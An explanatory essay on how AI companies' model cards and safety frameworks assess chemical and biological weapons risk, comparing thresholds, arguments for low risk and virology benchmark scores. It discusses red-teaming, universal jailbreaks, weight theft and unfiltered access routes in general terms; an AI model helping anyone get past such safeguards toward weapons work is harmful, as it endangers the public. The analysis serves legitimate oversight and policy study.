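# Chemical, biological and nuclear risk claims in AI model cards: what they can and cannot establish

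## What is a model card, and why does it discuss weapons?

A model card is a document that an AI company publishes when it launches a model. It describes what the model can do, how the company's staff and outside experts tested it, and what risks it may carry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both call theirs "system cards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, is more than two hundred pages long and covers coding, hacking, honesty, political bias and many other topics. About sixteen of those pages deal with whether the model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe involving known weapons of this kind to be "low, but still not negligible".

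Companies that sell chatbots write about weapons because their models cover many subjects. Anthropic pointed out in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) are trained on papers, books and online discussion from almost every field, including virology and synthetic biology. Much of the knowledge that helps a medical researcher would also help someone who wants to cause harm.

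### Cards, risk reports and frameworks

Readers need two other documents to fully understand a model card. One is the company's safety framework, its standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a table with three columns: a dangerous ability, the protections Anthropic plans to apply once a model has it, and the case for safety that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and writes that it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations in the third column on its own.

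The other document is the risk report, a periodic assessment of all of a company's models. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, regardless of what it launches in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under its current policy. It covered models the company ran only internally as well as those on sale, and discussed both their abilities and the safeguards around them. Anthropic's framework also requires it to explain in these reports whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, which is not required in a launch document.

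The launch of Mythos 5.1 shows how the documents fit together. The framework defined the ability to test for, which Anthropic labels CB-1, as giving serious help to people with basic scientific training who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic's staff and outside specialists then tested several snapshots of the model. In the card, Anthropic reported the results and listed the protections in place. It also wrote that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has crossed this threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as though it had. Anthropic referred readers to its August risk report for the reasons those protections make the risk low. That report covers the company's models as of 15 July, some weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out.

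A person who reads only the card gets the test results and the verdict, but must look elsewhere for most of the argument connecting them. That argument concerns earlier models, and the card adds a claim that the new model doesn't change the risks much. Relying on the earlier argument is sensible when a model closely resembles its predecessor and riskier when it doesn't. Anthropic's framework requires the company to publish a new analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, though Anthropic itself decides when a model qualifies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on threat modelling and safeguards alongside the test results, so OpenAI seems to put more in one place.

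The frameworks also change. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since February. "Below the threshold" may therefore mean different things in two cards published half a year apart.

### The vocabulary

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. For example, a nerve agent is a chemical weapon and a "dirty bomb" is a radiological one. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and where AI would help. One of Anthropic's threat models describes a small group with modest resources that intends to commit mass murder and seeks an AI model's help in obtaining a known chemical or biological weapon.

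Uplift means how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If one student in ten can work out a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and three in ten can do it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is threefold. A model can contain a vast amount of virology and still give no uplift to somebody who could have found the same material online. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained uplift the same way, as help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) uses the word more loosely, to cover the speed, scale and depth that AI added to the efforts of people who abused the company's models, which is a different quantity from a ratio of scores in a trial.

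A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and a model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic has CB-1 and a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and whether a model could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

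Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a capable model. They include training the model to refuse, filters that monitor conversations and block some of them, vetting of users who need an exemption, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could run the model without any filters. With Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic set the filters to pass most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic has continued to offer one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting.

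Safeguards interfere with testing because a refusal can look the same in the results as not knowing the answer. Labs therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to refuse less. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with such a version of Mythos 5.1, and even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Many of the biology scores in a model card thus describe a version the public cannot buy. They indicate what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen its weights.

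### Why biology comes before the other weapons

Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading labs had published by July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biological risk. Part of the reason is that the obstacles to making a weapon differ by type. In February 2026 Anthropic explained why it had narrowed its own assessments from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to chemical and biological ones. It argued that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work a great deal, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to get and that a chatbot cannot supply. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that supplies and standard laboratory equipment for biology had become cheaper and easier to get, which makes lack of know-how a larger share of the remaining difficulty.

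The rest of the explanation is that the worst case is larger for biological weapons, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Anthropic thinks a chemical attack would probably reach catastrophic scale only as a series of smaller ones, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Its February report cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and trillions of dollars in lost output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also ranks biological risk above chemical risk. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole "biological and chemical" category, so the single rating for both rests mainly on evidence about biological risk.

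People still disagree about how much of the obstacle is lack of knowledge. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and seldom write it down, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much this matters. If it matters a great deal, a beginner may still be unable to do the work even with a model that can answer every question. Past attacks are a limited guide, because terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons only rarely and with limited casualties. Anthropic places the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and in 2025 it acknowledged that its own staff were debating how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

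### From reassurance to precaution, 2023 to 2025

One early attempt to measure the danger was a red-teaming project, in which experts act as misusers and report what they achieve. Over six months in 2023, biosecurity specialists and Anthropic's staff spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of a Claude model, through an interface without the usual monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that models sometimes produced accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert's level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Anthropic judged the effect on a would-be attacker "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risk could become real within two to three years if nobody acted. It withheld the details as too sensitive, so the public could not check the findings.

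For almost two years after that, official assessments remained reassuring. Anthropic put all Claude models before Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 2, according to *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025). The company had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's system for laboratories that handle pathogens. The available experiments were reassuring too. Anthropic later cited one from 2023 that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people made with a language model and those they made with the internet alone. A laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 also showed no uplift, but it had only eight participants and was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

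The turning point came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which meant filters aimed narrowly at weapons work and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said that, given the model's better test scores, it could no longer confidently rule out serious help to people with basic scientific training, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. It felt it could still rule out such help from Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation. In a weapons-planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was slightly below the threshold Anthropic had set for the stricter safeguards.

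OpenAI followed within two months. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the news site Axios that he expected some successors to the company's o3 model to reach High. On 17 July the company launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, that the new one was somewhat better, and that a series of small improvements can take a model past it.

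A rating of High or CB-1 may mean only that the lab could not rule out an ability, which is weaker than a finding that the model has it. These decisions did, however, change what a low-risk verdict depends on. Anthropic still regards its older models as low-risk because their abilities are limited, and that claim would hold even if every filter failed. For Opus 4 and its successors, the company also relies on safeguards, so the verdict also depends on how well those safeguards work.

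### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Developers first applied chemical and biological risk classifications to their models as a precaution, and now do so routinely. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it does Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested one of the two before its release, including a variant without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology.

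Once a lab treats a model as past CB-1, it has less reason to measure how far past it is, and a model that barely qualifies can get the same label as one that qualifies by a wide margin. In February 2026 Anthropic said it kept its expensive trials with human participants for models behind the frontier, where the results could still decide which safeguards apply. For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, it gave the trial figures for Opus 4, which was by then nine months old.

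The argument is now about CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for that verdict, notes that the verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Two months later Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have reversed it.

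## What exactly is claimed when a lab calls the risk low?

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. It based the two ratings on different grounds. For novel weapons it relied on its models' limited capabilities. For known weapons it relied on limited capabilities for its weaker models and on safeguards for its stronger ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubted that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and thought the verdict would partly depend on impressions.

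Labs use four arguments for calling the risk low, and often combine them. A lab may argue that the model lacks the ability to help, that it has the ability but safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it, that the chain of events leading to a catastrophe is improbable, or that the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. These arguments need different evidence and fail in different ways.

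### The model lacks the ability

The argument from inability runs like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would need at least a certain amount of help.
2. The model gives less help than that, even when testers try hard to get its best performance.
3. Nobody will get much more out of the model after launch than the testers did.

If all three hold, the risk is low even for an attacker with unrestricted access.

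To show how much help an attacker needs, a lab has to study how people make such weapons and where they get stuck. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons, so it had only a rough idea of the threshold it was measuring its models against. To show what the model can do, the lab needs demanding tests of a helpful-only version, with good tools and plenty of time. The premise about what happens after launch is harder to support, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. For example, Anthropic had removed some hazardous material from its training data, but thought a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the effect by training the stolen model further.

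This argument expires as models improve, and it depends on where the lab draws the line.

### Where each lab draws the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contain each company's current thresholds. OpenAI's rows in the table follow the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Which weapons | How much help | What follows |
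|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Filters, vetting of exempt users, continual red teaming, security for the weights |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
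| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known chemical or biological threats | Meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | Sufficient safeguards before launch |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | Highly dangerous novel threats, or regulated biological ones if the model works alone | Enough for an expert to develop a novel threat, or for the model to complete the whole process | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
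| Google, Tracked Capability Level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Proportionate safeguards and a review of the remaining risk |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Safeguards, a written safety case and approval before launch, and tighter security |

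The companies measure different things. OpenAI's High threshold is based on what a novice could make, while Google's is based on how much harm would result. Google must therefore also estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate thresholds for novel weapons, but Google does not. A model could be below one company's threshold and above another's without either company having made a mistake.

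A lab may still release a model that crosses its highest risk threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against misuse and stricter isolation inside the company.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, takes another approach. Its August 2025 framework tied deployment to the model's behaviour: the model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. That is a test of refusals and shows nothing about what the model could do for somebody who got past them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does report ability, through scores on public tests. On one expert-level virology test the model got 54% against a human baseline of 22%. But xAI named no score at which it would regard the model as giving dangerous help. It concluded that Grok 4.20, with safeguards,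 did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models", which is reassuring only if the earlier generations were safe.

### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has worded its upper threshold in three ways in fourteen months. In March 2025, according to the company's record of policy changes, the threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The February 2026 version covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to novel weapons. The new text is more specific about whose expertise is meant, a small number of world-leading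 specialists, perhaps hundreds, and about the baseline for comparison, a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a decent case for it. Almost any good research tool significantly helps a team of scientists, so the old wording gave little guidance about how much help was too much. In February, specialists testing Claude Opus 4.6 had generally found it a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, though not a consistent source of original ideas. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, but someone else could have applied the old wording to the same findings and disagreed.

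The timing made the change look worse, because Anthropic published its model card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two days after the new wording took effect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the new wording raised the threshold and that Anthropic's card was wrong to present it as a clarification. The critique also questioned Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations. Anthropic had based that decision on its judgment that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than an existing Mythos model, discounting two chemical and biological tests on which Opus 4.8 had done better.

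In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and said it weakened the policy. He objected that it treats missing expertise as the only bottleneck, so a model could help a great deal in other ways without crossing it. By August he thought missing expertise was a reasonable main scenario, but he still worried about considering no others.

"Strictly" is too strong, because the new threshold requires less damage than the old one. The February wording required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas comparable damage is now enough. But the new threshold also requires much more help to attackers, and that change has mattered. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers and still places them below the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133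 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the February wording, significant uplift would have gone most of the way towards meeting the threshold, and Anthropic would then have had to argue about the scale of the possible damage.

How bad it is to move a threshold depends partly on what kind of promise it was. GovAI noted that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, though he accepted that people could easily think it was more binding. Mowshowitz agreed that a company must be able to relax its rules on good evidence, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. He wanted a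 much higher bar for changes made when a particular launch is approaching, because that is when a company has most reason to persuade itself that the change is justified.

Anthropic might have made the same change even in a less eventful month, but outsiders can't tell, which is itself a problem. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by reporting its next few verdicts under both the old and new wordings.

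### When a lab cannot rule an ability out

"We ruled it out" means that a lab has evidence the model lacks an ability. For the claim to be credible, the lab should decide beforehand what result would rule the ability out. In one trial, Anthropic's criterion for ruling out serious help to experts was an average of at least 1.8 critical failures in the participants' plans, and the participants averaged 5.6. The threshold is debatable, but with an average below 1.8, Anthropic could not have ruled out serious help by its own criterion.

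The weaker claim is that the lab could not rule out that a model is dangerous, so it acts as if it were. Anthropic has done this since Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 it was still highly uncertain whether its models under stronger protections met the CB-1 threshold. The reason for applying the protections anyway is that filters on a harmless model inconvenience some biologists and use some computing power, whereas people may die if a dangerous model has no filters.

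That reasoning works less well as the precautions become more burdensome. In February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use relevant to novel weapons, because doing so could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of bringing that risk to a very low level would justify the burden on society. So Anthropic treated its models as having crossed CB-1 because it was in doubt, but has so far treated them as below CB-2 despite acknowledging doubt there too. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because Anthropic's best judgement was that its models fell short of CB-2, and it had no such firm judgement about CB-1. But when Anthropic places a model below CB-2, it has not always ruled out that the model crosses that threshold.

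Google tries to deal with the problem earlier by setting "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google decides that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too sensitive, but Google makes that judgment itself.

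### The safeguards hold

Anthropic's argument for its stronger models has roughly these steps:

1. An attacker without much expertise would need the model's help many times, over weeks or months.
2. Filters block that help, and ways around them are rare, short-lived or damaging to the quality of the answers.
3. Other routes to an unfiltered model, such as stealing the weights or abusing a trusted customer's access, are also very difficult.

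The conclusion is that few attackers would get enough help to matter, however capable the model is.

The argument relies heavily on its first step, which is why Anthropic worries most about a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards that works on nearly any question in the field. If an attacker needs dozens of answers, a trick that works once is of little use. But Anthropic acknowledged that somebody might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone. It thought this less likely but said it could not be confident, and it had less faith in its safeguards for that case. Finding out whether attackers need repeated help would take studies of how people use a model over a long project, because attempts to break the filters only provide evidence about the filters.

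The step about other routes requires a complete list of them, and Anthropic's was incomplete. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The filters had not been running on those platforms. The correction concerned access to the models and did not depend on new information about their biology scores.

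### The whole chain is improbable

A lab can also call the risk low because several things would all have to go wrong before anyone was harmed. In February, Anthropic made this argument about novel weapons. A well-resourced group would have to try to design such a weapon in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic found each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

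In symbols, the probability of catastrophe is

P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(release, given success).

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a serious attempt, a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that a success ends in a release. The chance of a release is then 1 in 1,000. But the later figures must describe groups that got through the earlier steps, and those groups are probably not typical. If half of serious attempts succeed and half of the successes end in a release, the chance rises to 1 in 40, even though the chance of an attempt is still 10%. So the argument needs evidence about such groups at each step. Past programmes and attacks provide little of it, and none of them had access to current models.

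A more basic limitation is that attempts may have been rare for decades whether or not AI could help, so their rarity doesn't show how the model affects the risk. To draw a conclusion about AI, a lab has to estimate which steps the model makes more likely. The model would most obviously raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it might also encourage attempts by making success seem possible.

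An improbable event can also be a large risk. Anthropic made this point about pandemic pathogens in the same report, arguing that the consequences are severe enough to make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are rare. When a lab calls a risk "low" because the chain is long, it should say whether it means the probability or the probability multiplied by the damage.

### The model adds little

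The remaining argument is that the launch changes little because other models already offer similar help with similar or weaker protections, those models would stay available if this lab held back, and the launch does not push anyone else to go further. To support this, a lab needs tests that compare its model with its rivals' on the same tasks and on how easily people can get past the safeguards. It also needs a forecast of what rivals will do.

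Anthropic defines "marginal" risk as the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. It defines "absolute" risk as the level across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. In February, it said that its verdicts on known and novel weapons held in both senses. The verdicts are therefore stronger than a claim that Anthropic is no worse than its competitors.

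How easily a verdict extends from one sense to the other depends on the argument behind it. If one model can't help an attacker, ten equally limited models probably can't either. A verdict that relies on safeguards extends less easily, because an attacker can try each company in turn. If he has a 5% chance of defeating the safeguards at each of six companies, and the attempts are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The real figure may be lower, because a method that fails against one company's filters may fail against the others too. Anthropic said it believed the absolute claim but offered no separate argument of this kind. Its definition also assumes that every developer behaves like Anthropic, so the actual total risk could be higher if some protect their models less well.

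The marginal argument on its own has a serious flaw, because every lab can correctly call its own contribution small or zero while the combined risk is much larger. Suppose ten labs launch models in turn, each raising the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points over what the previous models allowed. Each addition is small, but together they add a full percentage point. Or suppose five labs offer the same dangerous help at the same time. If one withdraws, an attacker can use another, so each lab's marginal risk is zero. Those marginal risks add up to zero, even though the whole risk would disappear if all five labs withdrew.

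One remedy is to measure ability against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023, and Google's critical level uses a world without generative AI. Rivals' launches do not change these baselines, but they can still affect what a company does after its model crosses a threshold. Google says the marginal risk of its own launch "is likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, and it lists this among the grounds for accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

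Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues in its policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do useful safety research. This is a real problem that no lab can solve alone, but if every lab follows the same reasoning, the total risk from their models can rise.

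Anthropic has limited its own use of the argument. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' protections, or delay, if it has strong evidence that every competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise applies only to models capable enough to automate AI research, and a lab will rarely have such evidence about its competitors.

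The premise that a launch does not speed up other developers is also doubtful. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may speed them up by attracting investment, revealing what is possible, or giving rivals outputs to train their own models on. It called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low-risk conclusions.

The marginal argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't take back the copies. OpenAI used a version of it in August 2025 when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not rely on filters or on banning users, since whoever downloads a model controls it. So its staff trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that even this version fell short of High. They also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing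 open models came close to the specially trained version on most of the tests.

The judgement that the model fell short of High is an argument from inability, so it would hold even if no other open model existed. The comparison with other open models is an argument about marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to the risk from those already available. That argument became easier for the next developer to make once gpt-oss-120b was available to download.

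## What do automated tests of biological skill show?

A lab has to measure what a model can do before it can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Many of the biology scores in model cards come from automated tests, in which a model answers questions or works through a task on a computer. These range from science quizzes to design problems that take a specialist several hours. Labs have moved towards harder tests as their models have passed the easier ones.

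### Questions about knowledge and laboratory work

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought many of the questions resembled science quiz questions. The set's makers intended it to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous material.

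LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills closer to a biologist's daily work. Anthropic uses four parts of it, which cover reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. It compares the model with a human baseline on each. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored below the baseline on all four, though only narrowly on three. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded it on all four.

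The protocol questions in LAB-Bench use published procedures with mistakes added on purpose. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a harder variant with 108 questions, which requires short written answers instead of multiple choice. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the test, and it uses their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its threshold.

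Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, each of which describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions in their own specialities and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the experts' 80th percentile. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

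That is more than twice the experts' average, but the marking is harsh, because an expert who finds three out of four true statements gets no credit. A virologist at work also knows her own equipment and can repeat an experiment that fails. The score is good evidence that the model has rare knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a virologist in a laboratory. Ho and Berg still considered this test far more informative than the other two, because it targets tacit knowledge.

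OpenAI has two more tests of such knowledge. One, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without having done the work or knowing someone who has. Its threshold is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. For the other, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratories, introduced errors and described what went wrong as a result. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

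### Long tasks and design problems

Making a weapon takes many steps, so Anthropic also uses two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model works as an agent, planning and carrying out its own steps, and has to produce a workflow and protocols for obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic's threshold is a score of 0.80. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of the tasks, counting the best of five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, which has lighter protections, had scored 0.635. Anthropic lists no human score for these tasks, so it is hard to say how skilled a person would have to be to reach 0.80.

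Anthropic had less evidence about novel weapons. SecureBio's creative biology questions cover inventive engineering of harmless biological agents, as a stand-in for dangerous ones. People with PhDs score 0.14 on average, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.603. Anthropic called this a weak signal because it was unclear how a score relates to a dangerous ability. The model's lead over people also varies a lot between tests. On difficult biology data-analysis problems, it scored 0.615, compared with a human baseline of 0.573.

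The RNA design task is one of the few with a large group of specialists for comparison. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given it to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. It works like this:

1. The participant gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement. Nobody explains what the measurement was.
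2. The participant works out how the sequence affects the number, and predicts the numbers for further sequences.
3. The participant designs new sequences that should score as high as possible.

Anthropic gives each model eight attempts and compares the average result with the 75th percentile of the human participants and with the best participant. The task is harmless, but Anthropic regards sequence design as an early step in many routes to a weapon. Dyno has never published the data, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

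Other tests involve only prediction. Both labs use data from Dyno on adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies, to test whether a model can predict which altered versions of the virus's shell will work. In September OpenAI added three more tests, which use unpublished laboratory data on the effects of small changes to a human protein, the interaction of some animal viruses with host cells, and the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI chose the thresholds for these three tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It said that setting them was difficult and that its approach was preliminary.

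### The scores of autumn 2026

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Where the table gives two scores for Astra, the higher one counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Model | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mythos 5.1 | 22.1%, average of expert virologists | 58% |
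| Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-6 Astra | 31%, their 80th percentile | 56% or 63% |
| Protocol questions with written answers | GPT-6 Astra | 54%, 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41% or 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | GPT-6 Astra | 80%, experts' joint answers | 63% or 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | GPT-6 Astra | 36%, 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48% or 63% |
| Two long virology tasks | Mythos 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
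| RNA prediction and design | Mythos 5.1 | 75th percentile of 57 specialists, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |
| AAV prediction, no labelled examples | Mythos 5.1 | Score of a freely available protein model | Above |
| AAV prediction, 5,000 labelled examples | GPT-6 Astra | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Changes to a human protein | GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Virus and host interaction | GPT-6 Astra | 0.75 | 0.45 |
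| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The first six rows concern known weapons. Both models exceed every threshold in these rows except the one for written protocol answers, and both labs already apply the matching safeguards.

The remaining rows concern novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower threshold on both of Anthropic's tests, while Astra passed none of OpenAI's four. Despite these opposite results, both labs placed their models below the relevant risk level (CB-2 for Anthropic, Critical for OpenAI).

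Whether a model passes an AAV test depends heavily on where the lab sets the threshold. Anthropic sets its threshold at the score that ESM-2, a freely available protein model, gets without any adjustment. ESM-2 gets 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at about twice that. Astra's 0.528 is below OpenAI's threshold but would pass one set in Anthropic's way. The tests differ in other respects, so these results don't show which model is better at the task. A low threshold gives an early warning, but models soon pass it. A lab can reassure people for longer by setting a high threshold, but it then has to explain why a model just below it couldn't give dangerous help.

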